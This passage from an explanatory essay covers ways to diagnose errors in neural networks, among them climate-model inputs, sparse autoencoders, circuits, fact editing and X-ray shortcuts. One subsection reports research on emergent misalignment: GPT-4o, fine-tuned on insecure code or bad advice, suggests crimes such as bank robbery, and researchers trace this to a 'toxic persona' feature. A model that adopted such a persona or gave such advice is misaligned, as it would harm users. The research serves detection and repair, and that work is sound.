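| Relative humidity and plume buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| CERA's learned numbers | 0.75 | 0.53 |

CERA did best on average, but part of its advantage may come from the warm-climate inputs, which the other two networks did not receive during training. When Liu and O'Gorman added radiative heating and had the networks predict total heating and moistening instead, CERA and the network with hand-chosen inputs performed about equally well in the warmer climate. CERA also remained weak in the lowest layer of the atmosphere, especially in the tropics, and they did not test it inside a running climate model.

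Liu and O'Gorman also trained a version without the distance term in the loss. It beat the original inputs, but less clearly than the full system, and its results varied more with the random starting weights, so they could credit the term for part of the improvement. They know less about what the encoder found. Unlike relative humidity, CERA's numbers have no name and no instrument that measures them, and the results suggest that different training runs may settle on different ones. CERA is at least as good as the inputs chosen by hand for repairing behaviour, but a researcher can learn more about the atmosphere from relative humidity, because its success supports a claim about what stays constant as the climate warms.

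### From a network back to a formula

In the comparison of cloud schemes, Beucler, Grundner and colleagues also used networks to find a better formula. They first added inputs to a network one at a time, keeping whichever reduced the error most. This selected relative humidity, then cloud ice, cloud water, temperature and the change of humidity with height. With only the first four, the network made errors on the low clouds off coasts such as those of California, Peru and Namibia, and the fifth largely fixed this. Those clouds form under a layer where humidity drops sharply with height, and a scheme given only the humidity inside a box misses the drop.

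They then used *symbolic regression*, a computer search through possible equations, to look for a short formula with the same five inputs. The best compromise between accuracy and simplicity has ten parameters, nearly matches the networks and splits into three parts:

$$C = I_1(RH,\,T) + I_2\!\left(\frac{dRH}{dz}\right) + I_3(q_\ell,\,q_i)$$

Here $T$ is temperature, $z$ is height, and $q_\ell$ and $q_i$ are the amounts of cloud water and ice. If the formula fails off the coast of Peru, a scientist can look first at $I_2$.

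In the formula, cloud cover is also almost four times as sensitive to ice as to liquid water. This was surprising because the detailed simulations used the same threshold for both when deciding whether a small cell was cloudy. The researchers attribute the difference to how ice and liquid water are distributed. High concentrations of ice are rare, so a given average amount of ice in a large box usually means a little ice in many places, and therefore more cloud. People could learn this about clouds, at least as the simulations represent them, by examining the parts of the formula.

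Even a short equation can contain terms that compensate for errors instead of describing physical behavior, though. One of the researchers' simpler equations included a term that multiplied cloud water by cloud ice and reduced the predicted cloud cover when both were present. They concluded that this term corrected for errors elsewhere in the equation and did not describe how clouds respond.

### Giving a network's structure a meaning

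Kieval proposes that scientists can give a network's structure meaning indirectly, by building what they know about the target into the *architecture*, the arrangement of its units and connections. He uses the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its design encourages the distances it estimates between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality. If amino acid A is 4 units from B, and B is 5 units from C, A cannot be more than 9 units from C. This design gives scientists some reason to expect that what the network learns will fit real proteins, although it does not make any single weight stand for a distance.

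Sunlight travels down through the atmosphere and scatters back up, so the heating at one height can depend on clouds far above or below. Beucler, Grundner and colleagues compared networks that predict this heating at 127 heights. Networks that combined only neighbouring heights at each step did reasonably well under clear skies but failed when there were several layers of cloud. A network that passed information all the way down and back up, in line with the equations for light, did about as well as networks with about ten times as many parameters. The pattern of errors suggested a problem in the connections between heights, and the researchers could explain in physical terms why those connections were inadequate.

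Kieval claims only that such a design gives "defeasible" support, which further evidence can overturn, and admits that the network's internal states remain largely inaccessible. The network that obeyed conservation laws shows that this support can be very weak. Its constraint was true of the atmosphere and ruled out one kind of error, but the network failed in the warmer climate through a different kind. A theoretically motivated design helps with diagnosis if the theory bears on the error being diagnosed.

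*Concept bottleneck models* give some of a network's internal values a direct meaning. Such a model first predicts quantities that people have named in advance, then calculates its output from those quantities alone. A person who sees that one of them is wrong can replace it and get a new output. For example, a network might estimate cloud cover from a satellite image and use that to predict how much sunlight the clouds reflect. If it mistakes sea ice for cloud, an expert can correct the estimate without changing the network's weights.

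The weakness is that a named value can carry other information as well. Suppose clouds cover 60% of two regions, but one has thick clouds that reflect 40% of the sunlight and the other has thin clouds that reflect 20%. Cloud cover alone can't distinguish them. Training for accurate output may therefore lead the network to report a cover of 0.62 for thick clouds and 0.58 for thin ones, and to calculate the reflected share as

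$$r = 0.30 + 5\,(C - 0.60)$$

Both predictions are then exactly right, and both estimates of cover look like small errors. If the expert corrects them to 0.60, the network predicts 30% for both regions, which is wrong by ten points for each. Researchers call this *leakage*. One way to detect it is to replace the intermediate values with measured ones in many cases and check whether the output becomes more or less accurate.

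## Tracing errors to internal features and circuits

Concept bottleneck models have internal values that people named before training. Most networks have no such values, so researchers look for meaningful parts after training. To diagnose an error as the pendulum student did, they need parts whose normal behaviour they understand and can test separately. Single weights don't meet this requirement, but other units might.

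### Sparse autoencoders

In the superposition example, we chose which directions in a layer's activations stood for a repeated year, a long journey and private lessons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network used to look for such directions from recorded activations alone.

Its *encoder* turns a layer's activations $x$ into a longer list of non-negative numbers $f_i$, the *latents* or features, most of which should be zero. Its *decoder* multiplies each latent by a direction $v_i$ and adds up the results, plus a constant $b$, to reconstruct the activations. Training adjusts both to minimize a loss such as

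$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The directions all have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

For a student who has only repeated a year, the activations are $(1, 0)$. Latents of 1, 0 and 0 reconstruct them exactly. The three arrows sum to zero, so adding 0.5 to each latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and latents of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 also reconstruct the activations exactly. The latents sum to 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty favors the first, in which only the latent for the true fact is active.

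The penalty favors short descriptions, however, and the shortest one depends on the data. Suppose someone trains the autoencoder at a rural school where the students who have repeated a year are exactly those with a long journey. These students' activations are always $(0.5, 0.87)$. A single latent pointing that way adds 1 to the penalty, while separate latents for the two facts would add 2, so training favors one latent for the combination. At a school in town, that latent would be half active for a student when only one of the two facts is true, so an analyst who named it after either fact would be wrong.

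In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 features for every activation dimension. Crowdworkers rated the features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. The autoencoders failed to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, so the features left out part of the model's computation. Many newer autoencoders replace the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the most active features for each input and setting the rest to zero.

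### Linking features to an output

The features that are active during an error are only suspects. To find out which ones matter, Marks and colleagues measure each feature's *indirect effect*. For example, a language model has to continue "The teacher" with "is" or "are". They run the model on this text but set one feature to the value it has for "The teachers", then measure how much the model's preference for "are" changes. If $m$ is that preference, $a$ the feature's activation and $a'$ its value for the other text, the indirect effect is

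$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid \text{do}(a = a')) - m(x)$$

The "do" means that someone sets the value by hand.

Testing every feature this way takes too long, so researchers estimate each feature's effect by multiplying the gradient of $m$ with respect to the feature by the change in the feature. This avoids backpropagation's dependence on how the network is written, because if a rewrite doubles an activation, its gradient halves and the product stays the same.

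The estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose $m = \text{ReLU}(a - 1)$ and the feature $a$ rises from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Marks and colleagues get more accurate estimates by averaging the gradient over ten points between the two values, which gives 2.1 here.

They use similar estimates for the connections between features. The features and connections with large enough effects form a *circuit*. They test the circuit by fixing everything outside it at its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. On subject-verb agreement tasks, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The comparison somewhat favors the circuits because they also include the autoencoders' reconstruction errors, each of which can carry a lot of information.

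A circuit that people can read may also leave out much of what the model does. Marks and colleagues hand-labelled an 86-node circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". The circuit showed how the model detects whether the subject is singular and carries that information past the clause, but it accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

*Attribution graphs* show what influenced a model's output on a single prompt. They use *transcoders*, sparse networks that predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. If researchers also hold fixed the model's *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between words, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. The graph records these contributions from the prompt to the output and includes error nodes for what the transcoders fail to predict.

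Since the transcoders stand in for parts of the original network, an analyst still has to change the corresponding features in that network and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. It also helps to try the method where people already know part of the answer, as Sober's researcher did when she tested her microscopes on cells whose state she knew. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses prompts that give the year an event began and the first two digits of the year it ended. If the event began in 1732 and the prompt ends with "17", the model should continue with a number above 32. Other researchers had already partly worked out how GPT-2 Small, an older language model, does this.

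### Dividing up the weights

Features describe activations, but repairs usually change weights, so *parameter decomposition* splits the weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and only a few should matter for any one input.

For example, a layer receives the readings of two thermometers, measured as differences from their averages. On some days both are one degree above average, so the input is $(1, 1)$. On the others, the first is one degree above and the second one degree below, so the input is $(1, -1)$. The layer's weights split as follows:

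$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The first component produces the whole output, $(3, 3)$, when the thermometers agree, and the second produces the whole output, $(1, -1)$, when they disagree. But all four original weights affect the output in both cases.

If the layer responds too weakly to disagreement, an engineer can double the second component, which changes all four weights. The output on days of disagreement becomes $(2, -2)$, while the output on the other days stays at $(3, 3)$. By contrast, training the boat network on one photograph of a lake destroyed its ability to recognize boats.

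The best split again depends on the inputs. If only one thermometer differed from its average on any given day, both components would contribute every day, and splitting the weights by thermometer would work better.

Another approach is to make the network easier to trace from the start. *Sparse-weight training* forces most weights to zero, for instance by keeping only the largest ones after each training step. Each unit then has few enough connections for people to follow by hand. This tends to lower accuracy or require a larger network, and it doesn't help diagnose an ordinary network already in use. Having few weights also doesn't make them meaningful, as the counting network for the staircase lamp shows.

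### From bad car advice to bank robbery

Betley and colleagues (2025) *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on a smaller dataset of insecure code. This made the model give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) traced this error from the model's output to its internal features and then tried to correct it.

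They found that fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect as fine-tuning on bad code. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, then asked it for ten quick ways to get money. Its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

To look for the cause, they used an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on part of GPT-4o's original training data. The search had four steps:

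1. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the latents in the middle layer.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased and kept the top 1,000.
3. They *steered* the model with each of these, adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
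4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The strongest latent was named "toxic persona" because it responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other latents responded to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had already learned from its original training data to imitate many kinds of characters. Characters who give terrible advice fit the new examples well, so fine-tuning strengthens the features for those characters. These characters also do other bad things, which the model now imitates too.

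A feature found by examining a misaligned model may describe the misalignment without causing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this problem by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists, then intervening on them with matched random directions as controls. In Mayo's terms, this is a more severe test, because a direction that merely described a misaligned model would be less likely to pass it.

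Analysts may also choose the features that make a good story. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the 200 features that had changed most in each direction. Most had no apparent connection with misalignment and responded to things like the structure of the prompt. But in every model tested, features for manipulation, sarcasm, roleplay and attempts to bypass restrictions became stronger, while features for refusal and empathetic language became weaker. That pattern would be surprising if the persona explanation came only from selective choice of features.

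The toxic persona latent also helped predict failures. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. With only 5% bad examples, the latent was already noticeably more active, but the models showed no misalignment on the test questions. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. This is a useful early warning, but the researchers already knew which latent to watch. They also note that the behaviour was easy to reproduce and that they could compare the model just before and after a short fine-tuning.

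Their main repair was further fine-tuning, which did not require using the latent or examining the model's internals. Fine-tuning the misaligned code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%, but that version remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) proposes using latents more directly, by blocking selected ones during fine-tuning to prevent the misalignment.

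### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the seemingly obvious idea of correcting an error by editing the part of the network that contains it, using facts that a language model had learned.

*Causal tracing* is a method for locating facts in a language model. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle". Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. Researchers then copy activations from the undisturbed run into the noisy run, a few layers at a time. If restoring the activations in some layers raises the probability to 0.46, it recovers about half of what the noise removed. An effect this large indicates that those layers carry information about where the Space Needle is.

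To change a fact, they used several methods, including ROME, which edits a weight matrix in a single layer. A simplified version treats the layer as a lookup table. The activations for the Space Needle form a key $k$, and the weights $W$ turn it into an output $Wk$. To get a new output $v$, one changes the weights to

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

The new weights give exactly $v$ for this key, but they also change the output for similar keys. If the Space Needle's key is $(1, 0)$ and another landmark's is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the other landmark's output changes 60% as much. ROME limits this side effect by using statistics about many other subjects.

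Hase and colleagues tested whether edits to a fact work best at the layers where causal tracing locates it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer language model, completed correctly, and replaced each with a false one at nine different layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results increased this to only 94.8%.

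ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

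Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to, so a change in one layer could override information from another. Climate modelers similarly made the clouds in their models more reflective to compensate for having too few. In both cases, a successful repair does not show that the repaired part was at fault. Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing answers a different question from where to edit, not that it is wrong. They tested short factual prompts on two models with up to 6 billion parameters, and other kinds of error may behave differently.

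### Consequences of an edited fact

If someone edits the model to place the Space Needle in Portland, the model should also place it in Oregon. Such consequences are the edit's *ripple effects*. But the model may have learned separately that the Space Needle is in Washington State, so after the edit it could answer "Portland" when asked for the city and "Washington" when asked for the state.

The student with the pendulum did not have this problem. Once she corrected the length, every prediction that used it changed too, including the one for a length she had not yet tried. Because the length is a representational parameter, the formula already specifies what depends on it.

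An edit can score well and still have this problem. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit changed the answer to the original prompt, carried over to paraphrases, and left answers about similar subjects unchanged. The edit in this example could pass all three tests while the model still placed the Space Needle in Washington. An editor could also write down the expected consequences beforehand and test them.

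It isn't always clear what consequences a new claim should have. The Space Needle was the symbol of the 1962 World's Fair in Seattle. If it stands in Portland, perhaps the fair took place there, or perhaps the tower has moved. This is Duhem's problem in reverse, because the new claim conflicts with several old ones and does not determine which of them to give up.

### Removing features from a classifier

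Marks and colleagues found a case in which internal features did help with a repair. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the training labels as well as profession did.

They traced the classifier's decisions to a circuit of 67 features, inspected each one, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. They removed these 55 by setting their activations to zero, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, the gender column gives the percentage of biographies for which the output matches the person's gender, so 50% means gender no longer predicts the output. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

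| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 removed, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although the repair used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The researchers could not do the same with neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to select 55 neurons for removal, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

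*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the method and got better results with an autoencoder specialized for the subject matter than with a general one. However, it selected features by their measured effect on balanced data, not by human judgement, so its results support using features but don't show that people can pick the right ones unaided.

Locating a fact did not help Hase and colleagues add or erase it, so the difference between adding and removing cannot fully explain why location helped Marks and colleagues. Another difference is that Hase and colleagues located facts by layer, while Marks and colleagues worked with much smaller, interpretable units.

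The available data probably matter too. Gender and profession both fitted the training labels perfectly, so the gradients could not separate them. The researchers supplied that distinction by judging which features were relevant. Wang and colleagues already had examples of good behaviour, so ordinary retraining was enough. If that is right, locating the error is most useful when people can recognize an irrelevant cause but lack labelled data that separates it from the relevant one.

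### When is an internal explanation right?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that an internal diagnosis is useful for debugging only if tests could prove it wrong. This requires a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success. They find that many current explanations do not meet these requirements. Changing a feature may affect several behaviours at once, a change may work for one input but not for a similar one, and different features may influence the same behaviour with no principled way to tell which is the real cause.

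The toxic persona explanation does fairly well by this standard. The latent became active in every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, and steering with it could both increase and reduce misalignment. They also used a fixed set of test questions and limited how many incoherent answers they would accept. The explanation is less convincing for particular behaviours. Steering with the latent produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour.

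An explanation can also fit one error perfectly without predicting others. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) examines why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model, answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 in a question-and-answer format but gets the same comparison right in a simpler format. Changing eight suspect neurons did not fix the error. Copying the attention pattern of layer 10 from a correct run into a failing one fixed it, and copying the pattern the other way produced the error. Sandoval concludes that features for the format override features for numbers, and that any eight of the layer's sixteen even-numbered *attention heads* (parallel units of the attention mechanism) are enough to fix the error.

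If the format features override the numerical ones, other comparisons should fail in the same format. But only two of the five pairs of numbers that Sandoval tested failed, and the repair worked for only one of those two. The evidence for the original pair is also weaker than it looks. The model was set to always choose the most likely next word, so a thousand repetitions of the same prompt are close to a single observation.

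The claim about the eight heads has further problems. Sandoval describes testing every choice of eight heads from sixteen 50 times. There are 12,870 such choices, so this would take 643,500 runs, but the paper gives the total as more than 3,000. Sandoval also writes in one place that the repair needs all 32 heads and in another that eight are enough. The transplant may well work for 9.8 and 9.11, but that does not show that the explanation of why it works is correct.

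In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask that an explanation do more than predict a model's outputs correctly. They distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. Suppose someone explains the difference network for the staircase lamp by saying that it counts the raised switches. This explanation predicts the right output for all four combinations of switch positions. But when both switches are up, the counting network's hidden units output 2 and 1, while the difference network's output 0 and 0, so the explanation is wrong about how the network works. An engineer who relied on it would also mispredict what happens when both switches stick halfway.

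Features that change from one analysis to the next are harder to deal with. Lee and colleagues report that the concepts an autoencoder finds depend on its training data, as in the rural school example. In one study they discuss, a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. The network can also vary between training runs, as the autoencoders for the Ising model did.

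An exact rule converts metres to feet, but no comparable rule converts one autoencoder's features into another's, so we can't assume they are two descriptions of the same system. A better approach is to test whether a different method gives the same result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work in which separately fine-tuned misaligned models arrived at nearly the same direction. This is good evidence for something stable, although models that start from the same original network may agree for that reason alone.

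Kieval's objection applies even when an internal explanation is correct. He argues that methods for producing such explanations mainly explain the network and so are "directed at the wrong target". The classifier studied by Marks and colleagues supports his point. Finding its features for gender showed why it failed and made a repair possible, but revealed nothing new about nurses or professors.

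The objection does not apply when people want to understand the network itself. Wang and colleagues wanted to know why GPT-4o had become malicious, and the persona features are evidence about that. For the grade network, an internal feature can at most suggest what to investigate. If an analyst finds that the network lowers its predictions for students with long journeys, she does not yet know whether long journeys harm their mathematics. She could investigate that without the network, for instance by comparing students' grades before and after their school moved farther away.

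## Finding patterns in a model's failures from outside

People can also diagnose a network's errors without access to its weights, by studying which inputs it gets wrong and how its outputs change when the inputs change. The same methods work for any kind of model.

### Grouping failures

Suppose a network classifies 10,000 photographs of moles and gets 500 of them wrong, an error rate of 5%. Clinics took 400 of the photographs in poor light, and the network gets 160 of those wrong, an error rate of 40%, compared with about 3.5% for the rest. This group is 4% of the data but accounts for 32% of the errors. An analyst who finds it can predict that the network will fail more often in poor light, which she could not have predicted from the overall error rate.

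Analysts can group errors by properties that played no part in training. Fraternali, Milani and colleagues (2022) surveyed 29 tools that diagnose errors in computer vision from inputs and outputs alone. One of the first, from 2012, broke down the accuracy of object detectors by the object's size and shape, the viewing angle and how much of the object was hidden. Other tools sort errors by type and estimate how much each type lowers the overall score. For example, a detector can find a dog but call it a cat, or recognize the dog but draw the box around it in the wrong place.

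If nobody recorded the lighting, people can't group the photographs by it, but a program can search for groups automatically. It describes each photograph by a list of numbers, often a network's activations, puts similar photographs into clusters and picks out the clusters with high error rates. A person then tries to work out what the photographs in each of these clusters have in common.

Some clusters will look bad by chance. Suppose the program divides the 10,000 photographs into 500 clusters of 20. Even if every photograph had the same 5% chance of error, about eight clusters would contain four or more errors, a rate of at least 20%. The analyst should therefore measure the error rate on new photographs that fit her description of a cluster. If the cluster was a fluke, that rate will be about 5%.

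A real group of errors can still have several possible explanations. Perhaps most of the dark photographs come from one clinic, which also uses an old camera. The analyst can predict errors at that clinic without knowing whether the light or the camera causes them. But if the clinic buys better lamps, she won't know whether to expect the errors to stop.

### Changing one thing at a time

She can test whether poor light or the camera causes the errors by darkening good photographs from other clinics. The network should start to misclassify these photographs if poor light is the cause, but not if the camera is.

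Stress tests apply the same idea more widely. The analyst decides in advance how the output should respond to a change in the input, then checks whether it does. For instance, flipping a photograph from left to right should not affect the diagnosis. Such tests need care, because an edited image may differ from a real one in other ways. Photographs taken in poor light are grainy, and darkening a good photograph doesn't reproduce the grain, so the network might pass the test and still fail on real dark photographs.

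Researchers can also add or remove information to find out what a network uses. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, describe how particle physicists did this with networks that pick out signals from background data. In one study, physicists calculated quantities from physical laws and added them to the training data, which hardly improved the network's performance. This could mean either that the quantities were useless for the task or that the network was already extracting the same information from the raw data. When other physicists statistically removed the information about such quantities from the data, performance collapsed, which suggests the second explanation but does not show how the network extracted the information.

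### Networks that recognized the source of an X-ray

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays held back from training. To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers made *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. The maps highlighted some areas that had nothing to do with disease, including the edges of the image and the markers that label the left or right side of the body.

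The researchers then tested the markers directly by swapping the marker in a positive X-ray with the one in a negative X-ray. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The random patches served as a control, since any edit might change the output a little.

The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, so any visible difference between the sources also predicted the diagnosis. The networks lost about half of their performance on X-rays from new hospitals, where those differences no longer predicted the diagnosis.

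A simplified case shows why the original test didn't reveal the problem. Suppose all the sick patients in the data come from hospital A and all the healthy ones from hospital B, and the two hospitals use different markers on their X-rays. A network that relies only on the marker classifies every held-out X-ray correctly, because those X-rays come from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital that uses A's marker for everyone, it diagnoses every patient as sick. If half of them are sick, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

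As with the ruler in the mole photographs, this diagnosis explains the errors but adds nothing to what is known about the disease. It also required medical knowledge. The saliency maps highlighted markers and cloudy areas of lung in the same way, and the researchers could tell that the markers were irrelevant because they knew how hospitals take X-rays and what radiologists look for.

Testing at more hospitals does not expose every shortcut. Oh and Jin discuss how hospital staff position patients for an X-ray. Staff may position sick and healthy patients differently at every hospital where researchers can test. A network that relied on position would then make the same predictions on all the available data as one that relied on the lungs. A sick patient in the position typical of healthy ones would distinguish the two networks, but no such patient appears in the data. Researchers would have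 to edit signs of disease into an X-ray of a healthy patient, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either approach requires them to already know something about the disease or the hospitals.

### Asking the whole model a question

Freiesleben and colleagues start from a question about the target instead of from an error. Since a network represents its target only as a whole, they look for the answer in its overall behaviour. Their procedure has five steps:

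1. State the question mathematically.
2. Check that a perfect model could answer it.
3. Choose a *property descriptor*, a calculation that would extract the answer from a perfect model.
4. Estimate the descriptor from the trained model and the available data.
5. Quantify the uncertainty.

In the grade example, the researcher asks what mathematics grade to expect from a student with a given Portuguese grade. If $Y$ is the mathematics grade and $X_p$ the Portuguese grade, she wants $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p = x]$. A perfect network $m$ would instead give the average mathematics grade for students who share *all* their recorded attributes $X$. She can get from one to the other by averaging the network's predictions over the students with Portuguese grade $x$:

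$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p = x] = \mathbb{E}[m(X) \mid X_p = x]$$

Her trained network $f$ is not perfect, but if it is close to $m$, then $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_p = x]$ is close to the answer. This descriptor is called the *conditional partial dependence*. Its general form is $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x]$, where $S$ is a set of attributes.

For example, suppose the network uses only the Portuguese grade and whether a student's parents went to university. The last column of the table is the conditional partial dependence.

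| Portuguese grade | Share with graduate parents | Prediction for these students | Prediction for the others | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 10 | 7 | 7.6 |
| 14 | 80% | 13 | 10 | 12.4 |

The average prediction rises by 4.8 points over six points of Portuguese, or 0.8 per point. A common alternative, ordinary partial dependence, uses the same mix of students at every grade. If half of all students have graduate parents, it gives average predictions of 8.5 and 11.5, or a rise of 0.5 per point. That figure shows how the network uses the Portuguese grade when parents' education stays the same. The 0.8 is the right figure for the researcher's question, because students with higher Portuguese grades have graduate parents more often. Like the 0.77 in the straight line, it describes only an association.

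The real data include few students with each Portuguese grade, so Freiesleben and colleagues added six copies of the data, each with every Portuguese grade shifted up or down by one, two or three points. They justify the shifts on the grounds that students' performance varies from day to day and teachers grade inconsistently. They averaged the network's predictions at each Portuguese grade and found that the expected mathematics grade depended strongly on the Portuguese grade only for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17.

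The uncertainty comes from *estimation error*, which arises because the researcher averages over a limited number of students, and *model error*, which arises because the trained network differs from a perfect one. Most of the uncertainty in this example came from model error. The confidence intervals were narrow for grades between 8 and 17 but wide outside that range, where there were few students, so the apparent lack of a relationship at very low and very high grades may not be real.

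### When the model is wrong

People can use this method to learn about the target if the data come from the population they are asking about, the network fits that population well, and the question concerns an association. The X-ray networks did not meet the first condition. Even a perfect model of their training data would have linked hospital markers to COVID-19, because the two occurred together in those data.

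Checking the fit is hard. A large prediction error may mean that the model is poor, or that the recorded attributes do not determine the grade. The confidence intervals can also miss errors. The one that covers both sources of uncertainty assumes that networks trained on many different samples would be right on average, and Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this.

Suppose a penalty on large weights makes every network's predictions 2 points too low for students at an unusually strong school. If 30% of the students with a Portuguese grade of 14 attend that school, the average prediction at that grade is 0.6 points too low. Retraining on new samples produces the same mistake, so the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value.

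The network's errors can also cancel out. If its predictions are 2 points too high for a fifth of the students and half a point too low for the rest, the average is right even though every prediction is wrong. The researcher can then learn the students' average grade from the network, but she should not use it to predict any one student's grade.

She could average the students' actual mathematics grades instead of using the network. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against their method if another way of calculating the answer is more reliable. They recommend it mainly when the attributes are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or lies in the future. For instance, she could apply the network to thousands of students who have not yet taken the mathematics exam.

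A researcher can test a property descriptor against new data, which she can't do with an individual weight. Suppose the descriptor gives an average mathematics grade of 12.4 for students with a Portuguese grade of 14, but new students with that Portuguese grade average 11. She then knows that a specific claim about students is false, but she still faces Duhem's problem of working out which assumption to blame. The network may fit badly, the original sample may have been unusual, or the schools may have changed. She can check these possibilities separately, though she can't trace the mistake to a particular part of the network.

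### Can an explanation of the model explain the world?

Saliency maps and property descriptors are *post-hoc* explanations, which people apply to a model after training. Critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin object that these explanations only approximate what the model does. A completely accurate explanation of a complex network would be as hard to understand as the network, so a simpler one has to leave something out or get something wrong.

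Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts this but argues that such explanations can still be useful to science. Scientists also learn from simplified models that they know to be false in some respects. Oh asks researchers to state the limits within which an explanation holds ("bounded factivity") and to treat it as one step in a process that includes knowledge of the subject and new tests ("mediated understanding").

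Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes in which Klein and colleagues trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the best network relied more on two other types of cell and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells, so the researchers measured how far these were from the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. The islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. This suggests that signals from fat cells affect the islets, although the association alone does not establish it.

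The example supports Oh's claim that post-hoc explanations can lead to discoveries. But the evidence for the discovery is the measured distance, which people can check without trusting the network or the explanation. Oh also argues that accepting an approximate explanation of a model is like accepting an approximate model of the world. This comparison overlooks that an explanation can misrepresent the network, which can in turn misrepresent the world, whereas a conventional model can misrepresent only the world. Oh acknowledges that the defence relies on a single case study and provides no way to measure whether an explanation's limits are adequate.

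In the 2026 paper, Oh and Jin argue that closing both of these gaps would still not show how the phenomenon works. They call a model *reliable* if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation *faithful* if it correctly describes the model. Even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation, they argue, could reach its predictions in a different way from how the world produces its outcomes.

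The two networks for the staircase lamp illustrate this point. Both are right for all four switch positions, but a faithful explanation would describe counting for one and subtraction for the other. The real circuit is just wires that let current through in two of the four positions, without counting or subtracting. An electrician would have to look at the wiring to find this out.

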